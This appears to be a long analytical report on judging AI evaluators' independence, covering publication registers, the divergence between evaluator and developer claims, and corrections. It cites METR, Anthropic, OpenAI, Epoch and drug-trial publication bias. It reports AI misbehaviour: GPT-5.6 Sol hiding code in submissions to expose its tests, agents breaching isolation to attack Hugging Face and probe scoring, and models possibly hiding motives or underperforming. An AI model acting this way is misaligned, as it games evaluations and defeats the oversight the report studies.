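To interpret the share of an evaluator's engagements that led to a published report, readers also need to know how long after testing each report came out and how much of it the developer redacted. Suppose an evaluator started ten engagements and published seven reports. Three came out more than a year late, and a fourth had its conclusions blacked out. The publication share is 70 percent, but only three of the ten engagements produced a report that was on time and had its conclusions intact.

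Outsiders can't calculate this without a register in which evaluators list each engagement when it starts. Evaluators that listed engagements only at the end could leave out the ones that went badly. An entry could be short, giving the evaluator, the developer, the question, the planned tests, the right to publish and the date by which a report is due. If the developer wants to keep an unreleased model secret, the entry can use a code name until release.

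Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins and justify any later change. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid outcome, so that a developer can't escape a bad verdict by withholding information. This matters for a register too, because if a developer refused to provide the necessary records, the evaluator would still have a result to publish.

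By May 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives this total but does not list the evaluations. CAISI has published detailed results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and, with UK AISI, for Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies. Outsiders therefore can't match the evaluations to reports or check whether CAISI publishes as readily about American developers.

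New state laws will help a little. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law that requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but it doesn't require them to register each audit. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, so outsiders will at least know how many audits there should be.

### Evidence from antidepressant trials

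Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. Under clinical-trial registration, researchers enter a trial's design and main outcome in a public database before they enrol patients. Anyone can later check whether the researchers published their results and reported the outcome they had promised. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* reports that twelve medical journals agreed to accept only trials registered in advance, to stop researchers from revising their hypotheses afterwards. Registration became a requirement in 2005, and a 2007 American law required researchers to report results.

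The best-known evidence comes from trials that mostly predate these rules. To get a drug approved, American drug companies have to report all their mid- and late-stage trials of it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the FDA's files are a complete register even when journals publish only some of the trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and his co-authors took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical literature for each trial.

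| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) appeared positive, but the FDA considered only 38 of 74 trials (51 percent) positive. The journals also made the drugs look more effective, by 32 percent overall and by 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs.

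Of the 74 trials, 51 were published, or 69 percent. The share was 97 percent for positive trials and 39 percent for the others. Even 39 percent overstates how openly the other results were reported, because Turner and his co-authors judged that 11 of those 14 published trials were presented in a way that conveyed a positive outcome. An AI evaluator could give a similarly misleading impression by leading its report with whichever test went well. Outsiders should therefore calculate the publication share separately for welcome and unwelcome results, and compare each report with the question recorded in the register.

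The 2008 study could not establish whether the companies never submitted the papers or journals rejected them. AI evaluators have less of an excuse for leaving results unpublished, since most can post them on their own websites.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, or 47 percent of the negative trials, compared with 11 percent among the older trials by their count. The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effects half as much as those of the older drugs.

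The list of trials suggests that registration helped get results published. Of the 30 trials, 22 have a number in a public registry, and all of these were published. Of the eight without a number, six were never published, all of them negative. The trials without numbers may be older, so changing habits could explain part of the gap. Registration also didn't guarantee honest reporting. A journal article presented two of the registered negative trials as statistically significant, although the FDA had found that they were not.

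### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published a result from its test of GPT-5.6 Sol that embarrassed both the developer and itself. Sol cheated so often that its time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, depended on how METR scored the cheating. In some tasks, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would face.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
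|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The range for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work because METR had no data on several of the most informative long tasks after discarding attempts that involved cheating. METR did not call any of the three estimates robust.

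By publishing all three estimates for Sol, METR admitted that its best-known measure had broken down. It could easily have published only the 11.3 hours from its usual method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure would have put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. It would also have been consistent with OpenAI's claim in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol did not reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Publishing only the 270 hours would have won METR more attention.

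This is good evidence of METR's candour, but outsiders still see only the reports OpenAI was willing to approve. METR also based its view that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

### A trial with novices in the laboratory

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected the effect or behaviour in question. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In experiments with people, the usual problem is that there are too few successes to compare.

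*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main endpoint was success in all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference that chance easily explains (P = 0.759).

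Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without, but there were so few successes that they calculated the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model fitted afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

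The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, so companies whose models were tested helped to pay for the study. The main result suits them, since a developer can cite it as evidence that its models did not help novices much. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, has if anything the opposite interest, because evidence of danger strengthens the case for its work. Staff from six AI companies also helped to design and run the study. The funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication.

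The main safeguard against bias was registration. Hong and colleagues registered the trial on the website AsPredicted before the participants started, and their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. They later changed the statistical test and lowered the pass mark for one task, but they still didn't know the groups. This timing makes it hard to believe that they chose the main endpoint to suit the result. Registration does less to stop researchers from withholding results, because AsPredicted lets them keep a registration private until they choose to reveal it, so a trial that its backers abandoned could leave no public trace.

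The board had to weigh the ethical risks of publication, and it approved publishing a result that alarmed few people. It is unclear whether it would have done the same for a finding that AI had tripled the novices' success. A public commitment at the start to publish the result either way would have removed that doubt.

### Withholding results for security

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), gives the main ones. Test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can contain dangerous information, and a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would show attackers how to do the same. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being any more capable.

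These arguments support hiding the method, but they rarely justify hiding that a test took place or how it turned out. An evaluator can publish the model, the dates, the danger it tested for, the hours its experts spent and the conclusion, and give the rest to a government institute. ISED itself recommends publishing at least a high-level description of the data and set-up, and giving more detail to trusted bodies and the developer. Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing a structured public statement after every evaluation that gives its scope, overall result and limitations.

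Reporting that a particular model's safeguards failed helps criminals choose a target, even if the evaluator doesn't describe the attack and they still have to find it themselves. This justifies a delay while the developer repairs the safeguards. Software security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and AI evaluators could adopt a similar deadline. If the flaw can't be fixed, as may happen when the developer has already let anyone download the model, the evaluator would have to weigh the public's need to know against the help that publishing would give attackers.

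Security is also a convenient excuse for withholding results, because outsiders can't check whether a secret deserved protection. The decision should therefore belong to someone who gains nothing from withholding the result. Kalkar and colleagues would give an independent arbitrator the final say in disputes over access to information and would not let companies suppress important findings on grounds of confidentiality. An evaluator could apply the same principle by publishing how many results it withheld for security and who agreed to each decision.

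### How evaluators could game the publication share

The simplest way for an evaluator to protect a developer from an adverse finding is to delay publishing it until the developer has replaced the model. The report still counts as published, but it no longer harms sales, and customers learn of the fault too late to act on it. Outsiders can guard against this by counting only reports published within a set period after testing ends, such as six months, and by noting whether the developer still offered the model when the report appeared.

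A delay in publishing does not prove bad faith. Hong and colleagues published 180 days after their trial ended, an ordinary pace for a study of that size, though companies had released newer models by then. The two researchers from METR and Redwood finished their pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August 2026, and the public account came out 72 days later, on 22 October, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared on 26 June, 13 days before the date on OpenAI's system card. An evaluator would look suspicious if it took much longer to publish adverse findings than reassuring ones.

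An evaluator could also raise its publication rate with small null results. Suppose it published reports on 4 of 10 major engagements, or 40 percent. If it then ran 15 one-day tests, found nothing and published all 15 results, its rate would rise to 19 of 25, or 76 percent. Calculating the rate separately for large and small engagements would expose this.

Tiny studies can also mislead readers about the danger by missing large effects. If AI help raised novices' chance of completing a task from 0 to 50 percent, a trial with five people in each group would still find no statistically significant difference 81 percent of the time, because at least four of the five people with AI would have to succeed. With each null result, evaluators should report the smallest effect that the test was likely to detect.

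Evaluators could instead bury an unwelcome result in a longer report. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* cites a study by de Vries and colleagues, who found that 41.1 percent of negative antidepressant trials appeared only in pooled analyses, while 96.3 percent of positive ones were published as separate articles. An AI evaluator might likewise announce each reassuring test in its own post and put the worrying ones in an annual review. If every report cited its entry in the register, readers could find the buried result and see how prominently the evaluator had presented it.

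Finally, an evaluator might register only the engagements it expects to publish, which would make its published share close to 100 percent. Outsiders can check the register against the documents that OpenAI and other developers release with new models, which often summarise outside tests. A test that appears in such a document but not in the register would show that the register is incomplete. An engagement that both parties kept quiet about would stay hidden unless the developer also had to register it and an employee on either side could report the omission.

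## Public disagreement with developers' claims

When an evaluator publishes its conclusions, outsiders can compare them with the developer's claims in launch posts, safety reports and system cards (technical documents that accompany a new model). An evaluator usually risks more of the developer's goodwill by contradicting one of these claims than by reporting a fault the developer never discussed. Public disagreement is therefore a promising sign of independence, if outsiders can tell a real disagreement from an apparent one.

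### What counts as a divergence

A divergence is a published disagreement between an evaluator and a developer about the same claim on the same model. To count one, an outsider needs a published conclusion from each side. Both conclusions have to concern the same version of the model under the same conditions, and they have to be incompatible. The indicator is then a rate:

divergence rate = claims on which the published conclusions differ ÷ claims on which both sides have published a conclusion

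Small differences in scores don't count as disagreement. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 52 percent of a 100-question test correctly, and an evaluator measures 49 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results are consistent.

A divergence can concern one of these:

- the number, when both sides measured the same thing and got different values
- what the number means, when both accept the value but disagree about, for example, whether the model has crossed a danger threshold
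- the evidence, when the evaluator denies that the developer has shown its conclusion to be true, even if the evaluator accepts that conclusion

An evaluator that accepts a developer's conclusion but disputes the evidence for it is still disagreeing with the developer, because a developer that publishes a safety argument is claiming that the argument works. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to miss, since anyone who reads only the evaluator's conclusion will report that the evaluator agreed.

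### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's intentions.

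In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disputed part of the company's argument. Anthropic had reasoned that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide bad intentions, partly because it would have to plan the deception in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. METR replied that a model might learn to hide a simple motive without ever writing it down, especially if its training had penalised suspicious reasoning.

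METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A reader who compared only the final report with the final review would have seen little of this exchange, because Anthropic had already corrected its report.

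In 2026 METR began publishing its reviews in pairs. Anthropic gave METR a draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February, received comments two weeks later and produced a revised draft on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February draft, and a companion document covers the revised one. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

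Both objections remained after the revision, but METR dropped others. Anthropic's February draft had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, and METR had objected that other stages of training could have the same effect. METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals.

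METR grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one casts meaningful doubt on some part of the argument, and a critical one would probably overturn the conclusion. The table shows how many issues METR raised before and after Anthropic revised each report. METR supplied the 2025 totals, and the others come from counting the issues in its documents.

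| Review | Significant issues before | Significant issues after | Minor issues before | Minor issues after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

METR raised 55 issues in its earlier versions, and 34 remained in the later ones. At least 21 would have gone unreported if METR had published only its final views. METR listed each removed issue for the 2026 reviews, but for the 2025 pilot it disclosed only the totals, in a footnote. METR (2026) also recommends that readers use its review of the February draft, since it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

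Paired reviews sometimes show that an evaluator dropped or softened a criticism without letting readers check the reason. In the first March review, METR marked three issues as resolved by private correspondence and downgraded another for the same reason. In one case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was performing below its potential on a test of rare, deliberate attacks, but had not given the score. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low, and METR withdrew the complaint.

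Anthropic could also have vetoed both 2026 reviews, a power it no longer has over METR's reports. But it let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one had never appeared.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's sharpest disagreement in these reviews is over a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which was Anthropic's main evidence for its claim that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

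At first, three of the 16 answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. In March, METR warned that following up only with those who had given worrying answers might have pressured them to change their minds. By May, METR had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

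The wording of the answers was a bigger problem. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026, updated version), METR points out that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people chose it, and they could have meant any probability from zero to just under 50%. The survey's title also revealed that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model belonged in ASL-4, a category that requires stricter safeguards under the company's policy.

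METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

Opus 4.6's safe months on the market are reasonable evidence about its risk, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model in February. METR's agreement in May therefore does not show that the decision was sound when Anthropic made it. An outsider who recorded only that METR agreed would miss the review's most important point.

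In the last versions of the three reviews, METR judged 36 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 28, mostly agreed with 6, was uncertain about 2 and disagreed outright with none. But it found significant problems in the reasoning behind 13 of the 36. The divergence rate is 0 percent if only outright disagreement counts and 36 percent if disputes about reasoning also count. Anyone who publishes such a rate should give both figures.

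### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic made a more consequential claim in its next risk report, in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had reached the early warning threshold in the company's own policy, and thought it plausible that they already had.

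METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in that version, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

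The two sides disagreed about what the estimate meant. Both accepted a figure slightly below 2, which was consistent with Anthropic's public sentence. But such an estimate can't be precise enough to settle whether the true factor was above or below 2. If the standard error were 0.15, there would be a 42 percent chance that it was above 2. The one argument in Anthropic's favor was its view that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

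On the same day, METR published its wider assessment of Anthropic's pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the headline result, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was comparing the present with the past, whereas Anthropic's August claim compared research with AI and research without it, so the two results may not conflict even though they appear to.

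METR very roughly attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate. By METR's estimate, it would have risen to about 1.18 times without AI's contribution, so AI would account for a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The factor would be somewhat higher compared with no AI help at all, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period. The claims "twice as fast as before" and "not yet twice as fast because of AI" could therefore both be true. They also describe different months, and they don't meet the definition of a divergence.

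The gap between METR's estimate of 1.9 and the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 does not by itself show that METR disagreed with Anthropic. METR explained that it had included data on newer, unreleased models, and its 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, contains Anthropic's figure.

An evaluator may agree with a developer because it has seen too little to disagree. METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5 took only ten business days and did not contradict Anthropic's view of its own pace. In the wider assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to training data, computing figures and interviews with staff.

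METR also treated surveys consistently. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, just as it had been sceptical of the staff survey suggesting that Opus 4.6 was far from replacing a researcher. An evaluator that discounts the same kind of evidence whether it is alarming or reassuring is probably not favouring either conclusion.

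Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

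Anthropic may not have disliked the finding. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that the company's research has doubled in speed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent the autumn warning about AI's role in building AI. The threshold dispute was probably less welcome, because it suggested that Anthropic's public report had understated how close the company was to its own threshold.

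One METR employee, Ajeya Cotra, went further than the official review. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as writing that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. The review said only that this was plausible. The two judgments are compatible, because Cotra was assessing the situation in November and the review covered July. But when an evaluator's staff are regularly blunter than its reports, outsiders have reason to ask who softened the reports.

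### OpenAI, Epoch AI and the o3 score

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of over 25 percent on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems. It acknowledged that it should have been more open, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

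The arrangement fell well short of the standards for terms of engagement, because the developer paid for the test, could see most of the answers and kept its role confidential until its own result was ready.

Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 within days of its public release in April 2025, and the model scored about 10 percent. Chance can't explain the gap between that score and the higher one OpenAI had reported, since the margin of error on Epoch's 290 problems is about 3.5 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or an earlier set of 180 problems.

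OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, confirmed that the public model was a different one. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower-bound score close to Epoch's. So the most famous disagreement between a developer and a benchmark's makers does not meet the definition of a divergence, because the two sides tested different models.

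The episode is still evidence of Epoch's independence. While the new model was in the news, Epoch's staff published a score that embarrassed their funder. An outsider who had judged Epoch in January by its contract alone would have expected silence. But Epoch had just been criticised for secrecy, which gave it a strong reason to contradict OpenAI publicly, and one candid result does not show how it would behave without that pressure. The stakes were also modest, because a mathematics score is advertising and OpenAI had already released the model. An evaluator might find it easier to correct a boast than to challenge a claim that a model is safe.

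### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize gave the model two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of small interactive games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

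OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning the test has become too easy to measure further progress. ARC Prize, however, uses a score of 62.7 percent when comparing Astra with other models.

The disagreement is about which score describes the model, since nobody disputes either number. The 99.9 percent score supports the claim that OpenAI can build a system that plays these games almost perfectly, but only the Standard score is a fair test of whether Astra is better than its rivals. Astra's Standard score was about twice the 30.2 percent that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. Comparing 99.9 percent with 30.2 percent would have made Astra look more than three times as good, and part of that difference would have come from the software.

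ARC Prize's decision to publish both scores could count for or against its independence. It gave readers the less flattering figure on launch day, when OpenAI would most have wanted to control the message, and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. But it also verified the figure that OpenAI's announcement depended on. Leaving out the 62.7 percent score would have been a serious omission, but publishing it alone would have hidden a real capability, even though that would have looked tougher.

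### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. The reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR and Redwood also described how the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

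Agreement on these numbers is weak evidence of independence, because both teams depended on records from OpenAI's systems. Any honest count of the same records should give the same result. If those records were incomplete, both counts would share the error.

The investigators had more freedom in interpreting the agents' motives. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. It is hard to say whether this favours OpenAI. Stealing answers sounds worse, but it may be harder to prevent a large group of agents from breaking into another company to study how they are being graded.

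Their report covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The most awkward questions for OpenAI's managers are about the company itself, such as why the isolation failed and why OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If an outside report doesn't address such questions, readers can't judge its candour from the absence of disagreement about them.

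The investigators disclosed that they had edited their report after feedback from OpenAI, but readers would learn more from seeing the edits themselves. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports let readers compare the two versions line by line. Publishing both versions would help most after an incident, when the developer has the strongest reason to press for gentler wording.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

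An evaluator may disagree with a developer because it is independent or because it used a different method. Outsiders can often tell which by checking whether the disagreement disappears once both sides test the same thing. The gap between 1.9 and 1.7 largely disappears once the newer models are left out, but the dispute about Anthropic's survey remains because both sides were looking at the same 16 employees.

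Agreement is harder to interpret. In every review described here, METR accepted that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz's heading for what appears to be another review states that METR questioned the method but affirmed the conclusion. That would make five agreements in five reviews since October 2025.

Suppose an honest evaluator would agree with such a conclusion 90 percent of the time, because the models really are low-risk, and a captive one would always agree. The honest evaluator would then have a 59 percent chance of agreeing five times in a row, and the captive one a 100 percent chance. A reader who began with even odds would raise their estimate of the chance of capture to only 63 percent. Even that is probably too high, since the five reviews cover similar models from one company and are not really independent tests.

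What happened before the agreement is more revealing. Imagine three evaluators whose final reports each contain two objections:

| Evaluator | Objections to the first draft | What happened next | Objections in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | The developer corrected 6 claims | 2 |
| Yielding | 8 | The evaluator withdrew 6 objections under pressure | 2 |
| Timid | 2 | Nothing | 2 |

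A final review with few objections may come from an independent evaluator whose objections the developer resolved, one that gave in to the developer, or one that was timid from the start. Comparing the first draft with the final review reveals the timid evaluator, because its first draft was no more critical. To tell the other two apart, readers also need to know whether the developer changed its text. METR's list of removed issues quotes the sentences METR had objected to, so readers can check whether they remain in Anthropic's revised report. If an evaluator drops an objection but the sentence remains, the evaluator should explain why.

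Evaluators should sometimes revise their views in the developer's favour. METR did so when Anthropic showed that it had reviewed by hand the 4 percent of training environments that an automated scan had missed. In another case, Anthropic admitted that a test of hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. An evaluator looking only for reasons to criticise the developer, or only for reasons to withdraw criticism, would have reported just one of these changes.

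### Staged disagreement

If funders and journalists began to reward evaluators for disagreeing with developers, both evaluators and developers would have reason to produce disagreements. A developer gains from an evaluator that looks tough, as long as the criticism is harmless. The evaluator could dispute wording, request more detail and recommend further research, while accepting every claim that mattered. The two would not need an explicit agreement, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back can work out which objections are safe.

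The best test is whether the dispute is about a claim that a release decision depends on. A reader can assume that the evaluator is right and ask what the developer would have had to do differently, such as delay the release, add a safeguard, restrict the model or withdraw a public statement. If the developer would not have had to change anything, the disagreement is weak evidence that the evaluator serves the public.

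METR's reviews contain both minor and consequential objections. One minor objection was that Anthropic had confused text that people can read with text that people can understand. METR was right that these differ, but nothing about the release depended on the distinction. Its objection to the survey of 16 employees was consequential because Anthropic had written that its determination rested primarily on that survey. If the survey couldn't rule out dangerous abilities, Anthropic had no adequate basis for excluding the stricter category. The November dispute also mattered, because a company that crosses its own warning threshold can't keep reporting that it hasn't.

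Counting all objections equally would reward evaluators for staging disagreement. Suppose a developer's release decision rests on four claims. Evaluator A publishes 30 objections, none about those claims, and Evaluator B publishes two, each about a different one of the four. A looks fifteen times as critical, but its divergence rate on the claims that matter is 0 of 4, compared with 2 of 4 for B.

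To use this test, outsiders need to know which claims the developer's decision depended on. Anthropic made that easy by naming its survey. A developer could make it nearly impossible by listing twenty considerations without ranking them, since it could then always reply that the disputed one was not decisive. METR made a similar complaint in its 2025 review, asking Anthropic to specify which evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion. A developer that specifies this before the review starts can't later downplay the importance of whatever the evaluator disputes.

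An evaluator's objection is much stronger evidence of independence if it appears before a model's release and disputes a claim the developer needs. METR published its reviews of the Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 reports after Anthropic had released the models, so even a serious objection could not have delayed the releases. It could still have led Anthropic to tighten safeguards or withdraw a model, but companies find it easier to accept criticism of a decision they have already carried out.

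A developer could also stage corrections by leaving a few obvious errors in the draft it gives an evaluator and fixing them promptly. The paired reviews would then make the developer look responsive and the evaluator look effective. Outsiders can't see intent, but they can check which objections led to changes. If a developer accepts objections about presentation but never about thresholds, safeguards or release dates, its record of accepting criticism is very weak evidence that it is responsive or that the evaluator is effective.

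## Corrections, and clean reports that later prove wrong

Some errors escape both the evaluator and the developer and come to light only months after the report. In accounting such an error can lead to a restatement, which casts doubt on the auditor as well as the company. AI evaluation has no formal equivalent, but any of these events can show that a published report was wrong:

- The evaluator corrects its own result.
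- The developer amends a claim that the evaluator had endorsed.
- The model misbehaves in a way that the evaluator's report had made to seem unlikely.

In each case it helps to know who found the error, how soon the evaluator published it and whom it favoured. An evaluator that finds its own mistakes is probably checking its work, and a quick correction limits the harm. Whom the error favoured matters most for judging whether the evaluator serves developers or the public.

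### METR's time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives it about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its success rates:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert would need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the results. METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that until 3 March 2026 its method also penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

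A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so its success rate falls to half only among the longest ones, where METR has few results. A flatter curve falls to half at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, its time horizon under METR's formula is 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope of the curve. That is about 10.1 hours if β is 0.6 and 8.4 hours, or 16 percent less, if β is 0.65.

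METR's correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less, so the mistake had made progress look faster than it was. Developers that advertise progress might welcome such an error, and so might an evaluator whose donors worry about progress. But the correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported, which often spans a factor of two in each direction.

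METR recorded the fix on 3 March in the public update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and published its explanation 17 days later. It did not say who had found the mistake. An outsider could have found it, because METR publishes its analysis code and data. Outsiders had been refitting its curves, as in the online post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

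METR also looked for other weaknesses and reported that most of the reasonable alternatives it tried would lower recent time horizons further. One alternative, leaving out the tasks METR had made public, shows how an evaluator's result could prove wrong if a developer later changed its account. Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on those tasks. Its time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes with them and 7 hours 11 minutes without them. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on the public tasks. Anthropic said it had not, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

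If Anthropic ever withdrew that answer, METR would be in much the same position as an auditor whose client restates its accounts. METR would deserve little blame, because it published both figures and the question it had asked. If it had published only the 12-hour figure, readers would have had no warning. Outsiders should therefore hold an evaluator responsible for a claim the developer later amends only if the evaluator endorsed that claim without reservation.

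### FrontierMath's faulty problems

Epoch AI made a far larger correction. It had expert mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem, then ordered second reviews of a random sample, from which it estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

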